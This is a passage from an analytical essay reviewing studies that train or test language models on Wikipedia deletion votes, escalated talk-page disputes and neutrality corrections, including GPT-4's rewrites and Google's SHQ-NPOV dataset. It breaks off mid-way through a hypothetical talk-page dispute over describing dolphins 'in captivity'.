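Mayfield and Black then tried to measure how much each contribution mattered. They trained a model to forecast the result from the text so far, and compared its forecast just before and just after each contribution c:

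Impact(c) = ½ × Σ |P_after(outcome) − P_before(outcome)|

A comment's impact is half the sum of the absolute changes in the forecast probabilities of "keep" and "delete". Halving the sum avoids counting each shift twice, because a rise in one probability lowers the other by the same amount. If a comment raises the forecast for "keep" from 30 to 50 per cent, its impact is 0.2. A "keep" vote cast straight after the nomination moved the forecast nearly three times as much as an early "delete" vote, and more than five times as much as votes that came tenth or later.

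That could mean that speaking early persuades people, in which case the outcome depends partly on who happens to be online. It could also mean that the first person to defend an article found the sources that everyone else would have found an hour later. The formula can't distinguish between these explanations because it measures changes in a model's forecast, not in people's opinions.

### What happens when the votes are hidden

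Researchers have tried to separate arguments from votes by deleting the bold words, so the model must rely on the rest of each comment. Mayfield and Black's best model was then right 85.8 per cent of the time. *WiDe-analysis* (Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke, 2024) repeated the test on 18,528 discussions from January 2023 to July 2024, using eight possible outcomes. *Wikipedia is Not a Dictionary, Delete!* (Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke, 2025) extended it to Spanish and Greek.

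The multilingual results use F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of a model's "keep" predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of kept articles that the model finds. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when precision and recall are both high. When there are several outcomes, researchers can average the F1 scores for each outcome.

| Study | Discussions | Measure | Votes visible | Votes hidden |
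|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayfield and Black | English, two outcomes | Accuracy | 93.5% (votes only) | 85.8% |
| Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke, 2024 | English, eight outcomes | Accuracy | 79% | 73% |
| Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke, 2025 | Spanish, four outcomes | F1 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke, 2025 | Greek, three outcomes | F1 | 0.59 | 0.49 |

The rows have different numbers of outcomes, so only the drop within each row means much. Both multilingual rows show XLM-RoBERTa-Large, and the Greek test contained only 83 discussions.

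The models' accuracy falls, but not by much, when the bold votes are removed from the comments. This is weak evidence that the models are following the arguments, because the rest of a comment usually reveals its author's vote. For example, "Just a junk article, not notable" is obviously a vote to delete.

Kaffee, Arora and Augenstein (2023), in *Why Should This Article Be Deleted?*, tested how easily a vote can be guessed from the comment that accompanies it. They removed the vote and any mention of a policy from 100 comments and asked a person who knew Wikipedia to guess both. The person got the vote right 88 per cent of the time. One of Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke's models got it right for 94 per cent of the full test set of nearly 44,000 comments. A model can therefore work out the hidden votes and count them without judging whether any of the arguments are good.

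The design of Mayfield and Black's model makes this more likely. The model turned each comment into a list of numbers and averaged the lists, which removed any information about which comment answered which. It could detect that most people sounded negative, but not that one editor had refuted another.

The overall scores also obscure the fact that hiding the votes affected "keep" much more than "delete". In the 2024 study, the F1 score for "delete" fell only from 0.90 to 0.88, while the score for "keep" fell from 0.72 to 0.51. The share of kept articles that the model found dropped from 74 to 41 per cent. Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke suggest that editors express themselves more decisively when they want an article deleted.

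Larger models seem to have been in a similar position in 2024. Given a few examples and shown the votes, OpenAI's GPT-4o chose the correct one of the eight outcomes 77 per cent of the time, slightly less often than a much smaller model that the researchers had trained for the task. *An LLM Feature-based Framework for Dialogue Constructiveness Assessment* (Zhou, Farag and Vlachos, 2024) tested GPT-4o on 1,000 older discussions with the votes hidden and only two outcomes, kept or deleted. GPT-4o scored 0.909 on a measure of how often a model would rank a randomly chosen kept article above a randomly chosen deleted one, where guessing scores 0.5. But these discussions date from 2018 or earlier, so GPT-4o may have seen some of them and their results in training.

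Zhou and colleagues also had the closely related GPT-4 describe the discussions, then trained simple models on the descriptions. A model given only the descriptions of style and tone, such as whether the comments were negative or polite, scored 0.907, almost the same as GPT-4o. A model given only GPT-4's grade for the quality of the arguments scored 0.526, barely better than guessing.

GPT-4 gave a single grade to all the arguments in a deletion discussion, so researchers can't tell from the grade which side had the better ones. This result therefore doesn't prove that good arguments don't win. To test that, researchers would need to grade each side separately, hide the number of people on it, and check whether the higher-graded side won. The discussions in which a minority won would again be the most useful to study.

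### How "no consensus" becomes "keep"

Because an article normally survives when editors reach no consensus, Mayfield and Black count these cases as "keep" in their two-outcome version.

Their figures allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. Administrators closed 20.5 per cent of discussions as "keep" and another 6.5 per cent in some "other" way, a group that includes "no consensus". Together these add up to exactly the 27 per cent that count as "keep" in the two-outcome version. So in as many as a quarter of those "keep" cases, editors may never have decided that the article was worth keeping. A model trained on this label would learn to treat unresolved discussions as decisions to keep the article.

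Keeping "no consensus" as a separate outcome is more honest, but models have trouble recognising it. About 6 per cent of the discussions from 2023 and 2024 ended this way. Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke's best model identified only 31 per cent of these cases when it could see the votes. In their later analysis, the model predicted "no consensus", "keep" and "delete" almost equally often for these cases.

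Oddly, the model identified more of the cases where people had not agreed, 44 per cent, when the votes were hidden. Perhaps the votes made each side look surer than it was, while the comments showed people hesitating. The difference could also be noise, since the test included only 239 such cases. It would be worth finding out which, because a model that handles disputes about values needs to recognise when people have not agreed.

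The outcome also depends on local custom. The Spanish data in the 2025 study had no separate "no consensus" label, which probably helps explain the high Spanish scores. Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke also tested their models on Wikipedia's sister sites, reducing outcomes to "keep" and "delete". On deletion discussions from Wikiquote, a collection of quotations, a model trained on Wikipedia scored an F1 of 0.07, while one trained on Wikiquote scored 0.94. The first score is worse than guessing, so what that model had learned from Wikipedia misled it on Wikiquote.

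### What deletion discussions are about

Even a perfect deletion label would be of limited use for disputes about values, because editors debating deletion mostly cite notability, the requirement that a subject has received enough attention to deserve an article. Kaffee and colleagues collected about 438,000 English comments that cite a Wikipedia policy. Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke later kept only the comments citing one of the ten most common policies, which was most of them. Notability was the policy cited in 70 per cent of these, and NPOV, the neutrality policy, was not in the top ten.

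The dataset records only the first policy cited in each comment and leaves out comments that cite none, which make up 80 per cent of the English comments and 98 per cent of the German and Turkish ones. Editors who don't cite a policy may well argue about different things from those who do. But most deletion discussions are probably about whether a subject, such as a band or a local politician, is famous enough for an article. A model could become excellent at predicting the results without learning anything about disputes over values, such as those about abortion or bullfighting.

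Researchers have also asked models to predict which policy an editor cited. This label is attractive because it records a reason as well as a verdict. When Kaffee and colleagues' annotator tried to guess the missing policy from a list of 94, the guess matched the editor's choice 55 per cent of the time. That is far better than chance, but many of the policies overlap and some comments are very short, so more than one answer is often reasonable. Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke's best model reached 86 per cent on the ten-policy version, where always answering "notability" would score about 70 per cent. The label records only which policy an editor cited, and the administrator may have rejected that argument.

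### Escalation as a sign that a discussion failed

Most talk-page disputes never get a verdict, so researchers have inferred labels from how the editors behaved. De Kock and Vlachos labeled disputes by whether editors escalated them to the dispute resolution noticeboard. They reasoned that if editors had to ask a volunteer to mediate, their own discussion had probably not been constructive.

De Kock and Vlachos built their dataset, WikiDisputes, by combining the 7,425 conversations they had found through dispute tags with the noticeboard's archive of 2,520 cases. Volunteers had marked 237 of these cases as successes and 149 as failures, and had given the other 2,134 a "general closure". De Kock and Vlachos left out the general closures and tried to match the remaining 386 cases to talk-page conversations.

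The researchers had to match mediations to conversations on the articles' talk pages. In 118 cases, exactly one conversation involved everyone named in the mediation. In others, an editor had changed username or taken part anonymously, or the talk page had moved to an archive, so the researchers had to read the candidate conversations and choose. After applying the same length limits as before, they had 201 escalated disputes.

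Both labels have problems. An escalated dispute counts as unconstructive whether the mediation succeeded or failed, even though volunteers had marked 61 per cent of the 386 cases as successes. Asking for help is also arguably one of the more constructive things deadlocked editors can do. The dispute over Edgar Allan Poe, for example, ended in a compromise at the noticeboard but would count as a failure.

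De Kock and Vlachos count a dispute as constructive if they found no mediation for it. They acknowledge that the editors may not have known about the noticeboard or may not have wanted the extra work. The fenugreek quarrel would count as constructive if neither editor took it to the noticeboard, even if one of them gave up in disgust or opened an RfC instead.

To check the labels, De Kock and Vlachos read 35 disputes and judged for themselves whether each was constructive. They agreed with the label in 25 cases, or 71 per cent. Because the sample is small, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the rate of agreement is wide, from about 55 to 84 per cent.

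De Kock and Vlachos don't report how many of the 35 had escalated. If they picked at random, it can't have been more than a few, because escalated disputes are so rare. The check would then mainly show that a sizeable share of the disputes that never reached the noticeboard weren't constructive either. They conclude only that constructive disputes are more common among those that didn't escalate. That seems fair, and it is enough for comparing large groups of conversations, but not for telling a model that a particular conversation went well.

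### How well models predict escalation

Escalated disputes have a median of 16 contributions and the others have a median of 11, so a model could predict escalation fairly well from length alone. To prevent this, De Kock and Vlachos paired each escalated dispute with up to ten non-escalated disputes of the same length, which left 1,994 non-escalated disputes.

The researchers scored their models by PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Each model gives every dispute a score for how likely it is to escalate, and the researchers flag the disputes that score above some cut-off. A low cut-off catches most of the disputes that escalated (high recall) but also flags many that did not (low precision). A high cut-off does the reverse. Plotting precision against recall for every cut-off gives the curve, and the area under it is roughly the average precision. Random guessing gets a PR-AUC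 of about the share of disputes that escalated, which is why it got only 0.121 here.

The best model's score of 0.400 is therefore a real improvement, but not a very useful one in practice. At the cut-off where precision and recall were equal, both were about a third. The model would have flagged 46 of the 330 test disputes, of which 15 escalated, and missed 31 others that also escalated. In a separate run on disputes with more than ten contributions, the model scored 0.292 after reading the whole conversation and 0.198 after reading half, when a warning would be most helpful.

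The simpler models are more informative because they show which features of a conversation are associated with escalation. A model that used only toxicity scores got 0.140, barely better than guessing, perhaps because spirited arguments can look toxic out of context. Conversations escalated more often when speakers frequently used "you", and less often when they used hedging words, which suggest that a speaker is open to changing their mind.

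The abbreviation "WP", which editors use to cite policy pages, was also associated with escalation. De Kock and Vlachos connect this with "wiki-lawyering", in which an editor uses the rules against opponents and refuses to compromise. Another possible explanation is that editors who can cite policies from memory are probably also the ones who know that the noticeboard exists. In that case, the label partly measures experience with Wikipedia's procedures.

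Whichever explanation is right, training a model on both kinds of outcome may give it conflicting incentives about citing policy. Closers give less weight to opinions that ignore policy, so training on RfC verdicts should encourage the model to cite it, but training to avoid escalation may discourage this.

### Looking at what people do in an argument

De Kock and colleagues tried to measure the quality of a discussion more directly by labelling each comment. Their dataset, WikiTactics, contains 213 disputes from WikiDisputes, about half of them escalated. An experienced annotator marked the tactics in all 3,865 comments.

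The researchers ranked rebuttals from 0 to 7, extending a scale by the essayist Paul Graham that Wikipedia recommends to its editors. Name-calling is level 0, counterargument is level 5, and refuting the central point is level 7. They did not rank the other tactics, such as asking a question, suggesting a compromise or conceding, which help people coordinate.

Disputes with lower-level rebuttals escalated more often, but the link was weak, which suggests that escalation is not a good sign of a bad argument. The correlation between a dispute's average rebuttal level and escalation was −0.19, or −0.24 with a different way of averaging, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none. An average also ignores the order of events, so a dispute that began with insults and ended in careful argument looks the same as one that began with careful argument and ended in insults.

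Discussions often recovered from personal attacks. The researchers counted a dispute as recovering if, after an attack, someone made at least a proper counterargument and nobody attacked anyone again. Half of the disputes with attacks recovered. The share was 44 per cent among those that escalated and 59 per cent among those that didn't. The researchers' definition of an attack includes questioning an opponent's credibility, which editors often did in the same comment as a counterargument. There were 575 attacks on credibility and 65 instances of name-calling.

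These labels are more informative than a single outcome, and they also help to predict it. When de Kock and colleagues trained a model to both recognise tactics and predict escalation, its PR-AUC for escalation rose from 0.40 to 0.487. But one person assigned nearly all the labels, and people from different cultures may disagree about what counts as an attack. The researchers' best model for recognising tactics also missed all 44 test comments that refuted an opponent's point, which would have been the most useful ones to identify, and often labelled them as counterarguments.

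Two years later, Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4 for this kind of labelling. One of them checked 100 comments by hand and found that GPT-4 was right 86 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the feature. That is encouraging, but a model can score well on a rare tactic by always labelling it absent.

They then used these features to predict escalation in WikiTactics. Their best model scored 0.708 on the ranking measure, where guessing scores 0.5. GPT-4o scored 0.644 when given only the conversation and 0.520 when also shown 20 examples. Newer models may well do better. But even perfect predictions of the labels would differ from human readers' judgments in roughly three disputes in ten, if De Kock and Vlachos's small check is representative.

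### Asking the people who argued

Another dataset in Zhou and colleagues' study has purpose-made labels for 542 conversations about Brexit, veganism and COVID-19 vaccination, most of them between a person and a chatbot. Afterwards, the participants rated on a seven-point scale whether people with the opposite view have good reasons for it. This is only one of the things a good discussion might achieve, but the researchers asked about it directly. Wikipedia's archive has nothing comparable, because nobody routinely asks editors what they think of their opponents after a dispute.

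On the same dataset, one model, Longformer, seemed to predict the ratings moderately well, with a correlation of 0.37. When Zhou and colleagues looked at each topic separately, the correlation nearly vanished, because the model had learned to recognise the topic and guess its average rating. This shortcut would be easy to miss in a model trained on Wikipedia outcomes, which could learn that articles about garage bands usually get deleted or that disputes about national borders tend to escalate. Testing the model on disputes within a single subject would show whether it had learned anything else.

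## Neutrality as editors apply it and as models apply it

A Wikipedia article once said of a video game, "Most of the gameplay is pilfered from DDR" (the dancing game Dance Dance Revolution). An editor changed "pilfered from" to "based on". This edit shows what the editor considered neutral, so a researcher can learn from it without working out who won an argument.

A developer can teach a model neutrality by giving it the written policy, training it on past corrections like this one, or training it on examples that people write for the purpose. Anyone can copy the policy, and four writers at Google produced a useful set of examples, so the archive of corrections is worth the effort of using only if it adds something that the policy and written examples lack.

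### Learning from past corrections

Pryzant, Diehl Martinez and colleagues (2019), in *Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text*, collected edits like this one into the Wikipedia Neutrality Corpus. They examined 423,823 Wikipedia edits from 2004 to 2019 that editors had justified by appealing to neutrality. They discarded edits that probably also did something else, such as those that changed more than one sentence, replaced more than half of the words, corrected spelling or added a reference. Matching each old sentence with its replacement gave them about 181,000 pairs.

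They sorted 500 pairs by hand into three kinds of bias:

| Kind of bias | Before | After | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing (loaded or one-sided words) | Jewish forces overcome Arab **militants** | Jewish forces overcome Arab **forces** | 58% |
| Epistemological (hints about what is true) | He started writing books **revealing** a vast world conspiracy | He started writing books **alleging** a vast world conspiracy | 25% |
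| Demographic (assumptions about groups) | Marriage is a **holy** union of individuals | Marriage is a **personal** union of individuals | 12% |

The remaining 6 per cent were noise, meaning that the new sentence wasn't a neutral version of the old one.

Pryzant and colleagues used the pairs to train a model that finds biased words and then rewrites them. For each word, a detector calculates the probability p that the word is biased:

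p = σ(w·b + u·e + c)

Here b is a list of numbers representing the word in its context, and e encodes whether the word appears on linguists' lists of, for example, hedges or subjective terms. The detector learns w, u and c during training, and σ turns the result into a probability. The training target is 1 for a word the editor changed and 0 for one the editor left alone. The higher a word's p, the more strongly the detector pushes the rewriting part of the model to replace that word.

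When an editor had changed a single word in a sentence, the detector picked out that word 76 per cent of the time. Crowdworkers, who are paid to do small tasks online, did so 54 per cent of the time, even after reading Wikipedia's definition of bias and passing a test on it. So a model trained on past corrections does learn something about editors' practice that most readers can't see. Editors themselves may take time to learn some of it. Those with less than a month's experience made 15 per cent of the neutralizing edits, compared with 34 per cent of all edits.

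The best version of the full model reproduced the editor's correction exactly in 46 per cent of cases. Pryzant and colleagues read 50 of the failures and found that roughly two in five were good neutral sentences that differed from the editor's. Because an editor's correction is only one of several acceptable answers, counting only exact matches understates how well a model performs.

The corrections can also be questionable. In one pair, an editor changed a man's "exploitation" of leased labor to his "use" of it. "Exploitation" is a thick word, like "genocide", so replacing it with "use" removes a moral charge. That is good practice if only the man's critics made the charge. If historians agree that he exploited the laborers, the new sentence is just less informative. The corpus contains the sentences but not the sources behind them, so a model trained on it learns to remove the charge in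 both cases.

The task is hard even with cleaner data. Li and Zhu (2026), in *Subjective Multi-Bias Detection with Large Language Models*, report work from 2023 on WIKIBIAS, a smaller set of about 4,000 hand-annotated pairs. They trained classifiers built on Meta's Llama 2 to name the kind of bias in a sentence, and got an average F1 of 0.59, compared with 0.33 for an older model. One of the errors involved a sentence about parents who founded a school because they were "interested in providing a rigorous education for their children". The annotators had labelled it as biased framing, but the model classified it as unbiased, as plenty of readers probably would.

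### Giving a model the rule

Large language models have already read Wikipedia's policy, along with millions of articles written under it, so they might be able to apply it with no special training. Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Like an AI*, tested this with three models from 2023 and 2024: ChatGPT 3.5, Mistral-Medium and GPT-4. They took sentences from the Wikipedia Neutrality Corpus, half from before an editor's correction and half from after, and asked the models to call each one neutral or biased. The prompt contained one of three definitions:

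- a minimal instruction with no account of what neutrality means
- five rules from the policy, such as avoiding stating opinions as facts
- a version limited to wording, which warned against judgmental language, hints about how believable a claim is, stereotypes and unattributed opinions

The researchers gave the models each definition either alone or with ten labelled examples from the same broad topic. They tested each of the 18 combinations of model, definition and examples on 300 sentences.

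Overall, the models were right 58 per cent of the time, where guessing would score 50. The best combination, GPT-4 with the five rules and no examples, scored 63 per cent. The researchers also had GPT-4 reason step by step and write its own explanations of 20 examples. It then scored 64 per cent, but on only about 90 test sentences. Changing the definition made no statistically significant difference for any model.

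ChatGPT 3.5 labelled far too many sentences biased, Mistral-Medium labelled too many neutral, and GPT-4's errors were balanced between the two. Giving ChatGPT 3.5 examples cut the share of sentences it labelled biased from 83 to 59 per cent but hardly improved its accuracy. The examples seem to have changed how often it applied the label without much improving its ability to tell biased sentences from neutral ones.

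Many errors came from models reacting to strong words. One sentence reported that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a hypocrite for not supporting armed guards in schools. GPT-4 marked it as biased, explaining that "hypocrite" was an opinion stated as a fact. But the sentence attributes the opinion to the advertisement, which is what the policy tells editors to do. Mistral-Medium made the same mistake with a sentence about Iran's rulers denouncing the necktie as a decadent symbol of Western oppression. This is a serious failing in a model meant to handle disputes about values, because a neutral account of such a dispute has to be able to report the strong words people use.

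The labels probably account for some of the poor scores. One "biased" sentence says that on a clear day people can see across Lake Michigan, and it's hard to guess what an editor disliked about that without the rest of the article. The "neutral" labels are doubtful too, since an editor who removes one loaded word may leave others. To estimate the effect of one kind of error, Ashkinaze and colleagues randomly relabelled 5.6 per cent of the biased sentences as neutral, the rate of noise that Pryzant and colleagues had found, and accuracy barely changed. That check doesn't cover sentences labelled neutral that are still biased, and nobody knows how well a panel of experienced editors would do on the same 300 sentences.

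### How GPT-4 rewrote biased sentences

Ashkinaze and colleagues then took 200 sentences that editors had corrected, told GPT-4 they were biased, and asked it to fix them with minimal changes. In half of the runs it rewrote the sentence directly, and in the other half it critiqued the sentence first and then revised it. The researchers also tried each method with and without an extra instruction to change as few words as possible.

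On average, GPT-4 removed 79 per cent of the words that editors had removed, but only 37 per cent of its removals matched theirs. It changed about 14 words per sentence, counting additions and removals, compared with about 4 for the editors. Most of its changes were additions, whereas the editors mostly deleted. The extra instruction helped somewhat. When GPT-4 rewrote directly under that instruction, 47 per cent of its removals matched the editors', but it removed only 67 per cent of the words they had removed.

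Some of GPT-4's extra changes were improvements. An editor had changed a claim that an herbal medicine clinic "can treat" many conditions to "treats", which if anything sounds more certain. GPT-4 wrote "claims to treat" in one version and "provides services for" in another. Other changes were padding. Two of the researchers checked 48 rewrites for added material and found no invented facts, but they did find needless hedging and "bothsideism". For example, GPT-4 had expanded a sentence about which operating systems supported a feature with advice to check the documentation for the level of support.

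In a sentence about a wrestler, the editor removed only "awesome". GPT-4 replaced "gimmick" with "persona" in one version, and Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that it was arguably applying the policy more faithfully than the editor. But "gimmick" is the ordinary word in professional wrestling for a performer's character, as an editor who follows wrestling would know. Someone applying a rule against judgmental language might miss this.

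### What it means that readers preferred the model

The researchers showed 147 American crowdworkers a biased sentence with two corrections, one by a Wikipedia editor and one by GPT-4, without saying which was which. The crowdworkers chose GPT-4's version as the more neutral about 70 per cent of the time. They also chose it as the more fluent 65 per cent of the time when GPT-4 had rewritten the sentence directly, and 57 per cent of the time when it had written a critique first.

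The readers' view deserves some weight, since encyclopedias are for readers, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 is better at neutrality than Wikipedia's editors. The comparison didn't use the editors' best work. Each human correction was one person's quick fix to one sentence, and the editor may have had no interest in polishing the rest.

That is also the main reason to doubt the conclusion. One sentence in the study said that a language was "unfortunately" rarely used in Java, "especially because they think out of date". The editor removed "unfortunately" but left the broken grammar, while GPT-4 removed the word and fixed the grammar. A reader comparing the two will probably prefer GPT-4's version, and may call it more neutral because it sounds more like an encyclopedia. GPT-4 also changed "especially" to "possibly", which makes the sentence more cautious about why the language is rarely used.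 Whether that caution is justified depends on the evidence, which the crowdworkers didn't have.

The crowdworkers' preference therefore shows that GPT-4's sentences sounded neutral to people who couldn't check them. Sounding neutral is useful if a developer wants readers to trust a text, but it would be a bad target for training. Companies already train models to produce answers that people like, and Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that this may be why the crowdworkers liked GPT-4's sentences. A model trained on more such votes would presumably learn to write smoothly and hedge often. Editors would then have to check every extra change, because on a contested subject an unnecessary "possibly" can favor one side.

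A better experiment would correct the grammar in both versions first, give the judges the sources, and include experienced editors and people from both sides of the dispute. If supporters and opponents of a bullfighting ban both preferred the model's sentence about bullfighting, that would be much stronger evidence of neutrality than if a majority of all readers preferred it.

### Making the rule concrete

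Written rules seem to help more when they specify what to do. Sun, Xu and Li (2026), in *Beyond Similarity*, had a language model break Wikipedia's neutrality policy, about 15,000 words long, into 119 small rules, each with a condition and an action. A usable rule has to be more specific than "make the text neutral." For example, it might require the model to replace an unattributed evaluation with a neutral description or attribute it to a named source.

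They tested the rules on 107 sentences that editors had reported between 2020 and 2024 to the neutrality noticeboard, a page for raising neutrality disputes. For each sentence, a model checked every rule's condition separately, and the rewriting model received only the actions of the rules that applied. DeepSeek-V4, a recent Chinese model, fixed 33 per cent of the violations with no policy text, 64 per cent with all the rules and 68 per cent with only the rules that applied.

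The gain from the last step amounts to about five sentences, so it may be due to chance. The gain from having rules at all is much too large to be chance. A smaller model, Qwen3-30B, rose from 7 per cent to 63 per cent with all the rules. Another language model judged whether each violation was fixed, but two people who rated 40 cases ranked the methods in the same order.

The rules also led the models to change more of the sentence. On a scale from 1 to 5 for preserving the original facts, DeepSeek-V4's score fell from 4.7 to 4.1 and Qwen3-30B's from 4.9 to 3.7.

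### Learning from examples written for the purpose

Wikipedia's corrections contain only fixes to existing sentences, but a chatbot asked whether the drinking age should be lower has to write a new answer. *Improving Neutral Point of View Text Generation through Parameter-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Hoffmann, Ahlheim and colleagues, 2025) presents SHQ-NPOV, a dataset written at Google for this situation. It contains 300 questions on 89 topics that are controversial in the United States. Each question has an answer, a neutrality score and a list of sources.

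Four writers of different religions and backgrounds drafted the answers and criticised one another's drafts, usually for one to three rounds. They dropped an answer if it still hadn't won approval after two rounds of revision. They also wrote deliberately biased answers as bad examples for a model to learn from, and said they enjoyed this much more than writing neutral ones. All four reported distress at some point while writing the neutral answers, and the researchers suspect this came from having to argue for positions the writers fundamentally disagreed with.

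Fourteen annotators scored the answers from 0 to 5, with three to five people scoring each one. An average of at least 3 counted as neutral. On the drinking age, an answer that only complained about the law scored 0, and one that gave each side a sentence or two scored 4. The best answer, at 4.33, explained the current law and then contrasted the risk to young adults' brains with the argument that 18-year-olds are legally adults.

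The researchers used the dataset to train PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, and compared several methods. One used a written rule, a one-sentence definition of neutrality placed before the question. Another trained the model to imitate the 132 best answers. A third used reinforcement learning: they trained a second model on all 300 scored answers to predict how neutral an answer is, then used its predictions to reward PaLM 2's own answers. To keep the model from memorising such a small dataset, they trained only a few million added parameters and left the original ones unchanged. They tested the results on 1,190 new questions, some of them on 30 topics that the training examples didn't cover.

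| Method | Neutral answers, familiar topics | Neutral answers, new topics |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 alone | 40% | 43% |
| Written definition | 81% | 80% |
| Imitating 132 examples | 92% | 90% |
| Definition and examples | 97% | 98% |
| Definition, examples and reinforcement learning | 99% | 99% |

Another model, Gemini 1.5, gave the scores, and its verdicts matched the human annotators' on 95 per cent of the original 300 answers. That is good enough to trust the jump from 40 to 81 per cent, but not to conclude much from the last two points, which are smaller than the grader's error rate.

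Reinforcement learning made a clearer difference to the quality of the answers. The share with supporting details rose from 60 to 85 per cent, and the share that avoided oversimplifying rose from 69 to 91 per cent. But the graders didn't check whether the details were true, and Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that the model still made things up. The rewards also worked only after imitation training. When the researchers skipped that step and went straight to reinforcement learning with the definition, the model reached just 84 per cent on both kinds of topic.

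### A different kind of neutrality

The writers read Wikipedia's policy and tried to follow it, but Hoffmann and colleagues had deliberately changed its requirements. They wanted to reduce polarization by helping readers understand why other people hold their views, so they did not rank scientific arguments above emotional or spiritual ones. An answer can therefore give a widespread moral position the same standing as a peer-reviewed study. They acknowledge that this is "in stark contrast" with the goal of any encyclopedia.

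They also left out topics on which scientists agree, and topics that question the dignity of a group of people. Otherwise, giving views equal standing would lead to absurd results, such as a balanced answer about whether the earth is flat.

Giving each side equal standing makes sense when a dispute is purely about values. Brain scans, for example, can't settle whether 18-year-olds should be free to drink.

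Giving every widespread argument equal standing makes less sense where people disagree about facts as well as values, as they do on most of the chosen topics. These include vaccine mandates, genetically modified food and the teaching of creationism in schools. Someone can oppose a vaccine mandate because they value bodily freedom or because they think the vaccine doesn't work. A model that has learned to give arguments equal standing may treat both reasons the same way, whereas a Wikipedia editor would attribute the first to the people who hold it and check the second against medical sources.

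### How strict current models are

Newer models still disagree about when an article stops being neutral. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) had four models rate two articles on each of 1,394 politicians, one from Wikipedia and one from Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's model Grok. The prompt defined neutrality much as Wikipedia does, and the five-point scale ran from strongly biased against the politician to strongly biased in favor.

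Claude Opus 4.6 called 25 per cent of the articles neutral, Grok-4 about 68 per cent, Mistral Medium 3.5 about 83 per cent and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 87 per cent. They gave exactly the same rating only 24 per cent of the time, although their ratings were usually within a point of each other. All four rated Wikipedia the more neutral of the two. Models can apparently agree on which text is more biased without agreeing on how much bias is too much. Nobody has compared their ratings with human ones, so it is unknown which model is closest to an editor's standard.

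When Vlahos and colleagues removed the definition of neutrality from the prompt for a sample of articles, 86 per cent of the ratings stayed the same. Ashkinaze and colleagues had found a similar result with older models and single sentences.

Wikipedia already uses a model for a narrower version of this job. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts the site, has developed Tone Check, which prompts people to revise promotional language, and has turned it on by default at partner wikis. It also plans, in a related project, to show newcomers sentences with puffery in published articles and invite them to fix the wording. The model finds the problem and a person rewrites the text, which is the reverse of what Ashkinaze and colleagues' results would support. But promotional writing tends to contain obvious words such as "brilliant", and their models did best on such cases.

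### Rules or cases

These studies suggest that a written rule helps models write neutrally but does little to change how they judge neutrality. Rules roughly doubled the success of PaLM 2 and DeepSeek-V4 at writing, but barely affected the judgements of the models that Ashkinaze and Vlahos tested. One possible explanation is that a writing task leaves many aims open, and the rule specifies which one matters. A request to judge neutrality already specifies the aim, so the model may still use its own standard for what counts as neutral.

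Cases can move that line, as the ten examples did for ChatGPT 3.5. They can also convey things nobody thought to write down, such as what "gimmick" means to wrestling fans. Ashkinaze and colleagues connect this with the anthropologist Lucy Suchman's distinction between plans, which people draw up in advance from general principles, and situated actions, which depend on circumstances. Editors learn neutrality largely by working on particular articles with people who object.

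The Google study is the only one here that directly compares a rule with example cases. The examples scored 92 per cent and the rule 81, and combining them worked better than either alone. The comparison isn't quite fair to the rule, which was a single sentence in the prompt, whereas the model was trained on the examples. The people who wrote the examples had also read the policy, so their examples reflected the rule as well as their own judgement.

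Nobody has run the same comparison with past corrections. A researcher could train one copy of a model on 300 corrections from Wikipedia and another on 300 purpose-written ones, give a third copy Sun and colleagues' concrete rules, and have experienced editors judge the results blind. Until then, the archive is appealing because it is enormous, free and made by people doing the real job, but each correction is one editor's opinion, with the reasons mostly missing.

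### The hard part is due weight

An article can be badly biased even if every sentence in it is neutrally worded. Suppose an article on vaccines attributes every opinion and avoids loaded words, but spends half its length on a claim that almost no doctor believes. The article violates due weight, yet a model that only corrects individual sentences would leave it unchanged. On this view, researchers have been testing sentence wording, which is the easy part of neutrality.

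The studies largely support this, because their designs exclude due weight. Pryzant and colleagues dropped edits that added references, and describe single-word corrections as probably among the simplest cases of bias. Ashkinaze and colleagues studied wording because it doesn't require outside information. Sun and colleagues kept only disputes about a single sentence. Hoffmann and colleagues say they don't address how to find the perspectives an answer should include.

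Wording isn't easy, as the detection scores of around 60 per cent show, partly because it depends on weight. "Claims to treat" is a fair description of the herbal clinic only if medical sources doubt its treatments. When a user told Pryzant and colleagues' model to replace "massacre" in the phrase "the Lapa massacre", it wrote "the Lapa incident", which is a euphemism if historians use the original name. An editor has to know what the sources say before choosing the neutral word, so a model can't avoid the problem through better wording alone.

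A more promising reply is that current models can search for sources and read them, which the models in most of these tests could not do. Current models might therefore be good at estimating how much support a view has. Vlahos and colleagues came closest to testing this, since their definition required all significant viewpoints in proportion. But their judges received only the article, so they could notice a missing viewpoint only if they already knew about it.

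Researchers could test how well a model judges due weight by damaging good articles. They could delete the paragraph on a significant minority view, or expand a fringe view to half a page, while keeping every sentence neutral in tone. The model would have access to the sources and would need to identify the problem. Talk pages could supply harder cases, since editors argue there about how much space a view deserves and which sources support it, but the Wikipedia Neutrality Corpus doesn't include those arguments.

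## Turning a discussion into a training signal

Talk pages contain the arguments that are missing from collections of corrected sentences, but a developer still has to decide what a model should learn from those arguments. Depending on that decision, a model could learn from the same thread to check sources or to wear people down.

Suppose Wikipedia's article on a marine park says the park keeps twelve dolphins "in captivity". An editor named Ben changes this to "in its care". Another editor, Ana, reverts the change, and four more editors join them on the talk page.

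| Editor | Comment | Prefers |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | "In its care" is the park's advertising. The dolphins can't leave. | in captivity |
| Ben | "Captivity" makes it sound like a prison. We aren't supposed to take sides. | in its care |
| Carla | I checked ten independent sources. Nine say "captivity" and none says "in its care". | in captivity |
| Dev | Captivity, per WP:NPOV, WP:DUE and WP:PROMO. | in captivity |
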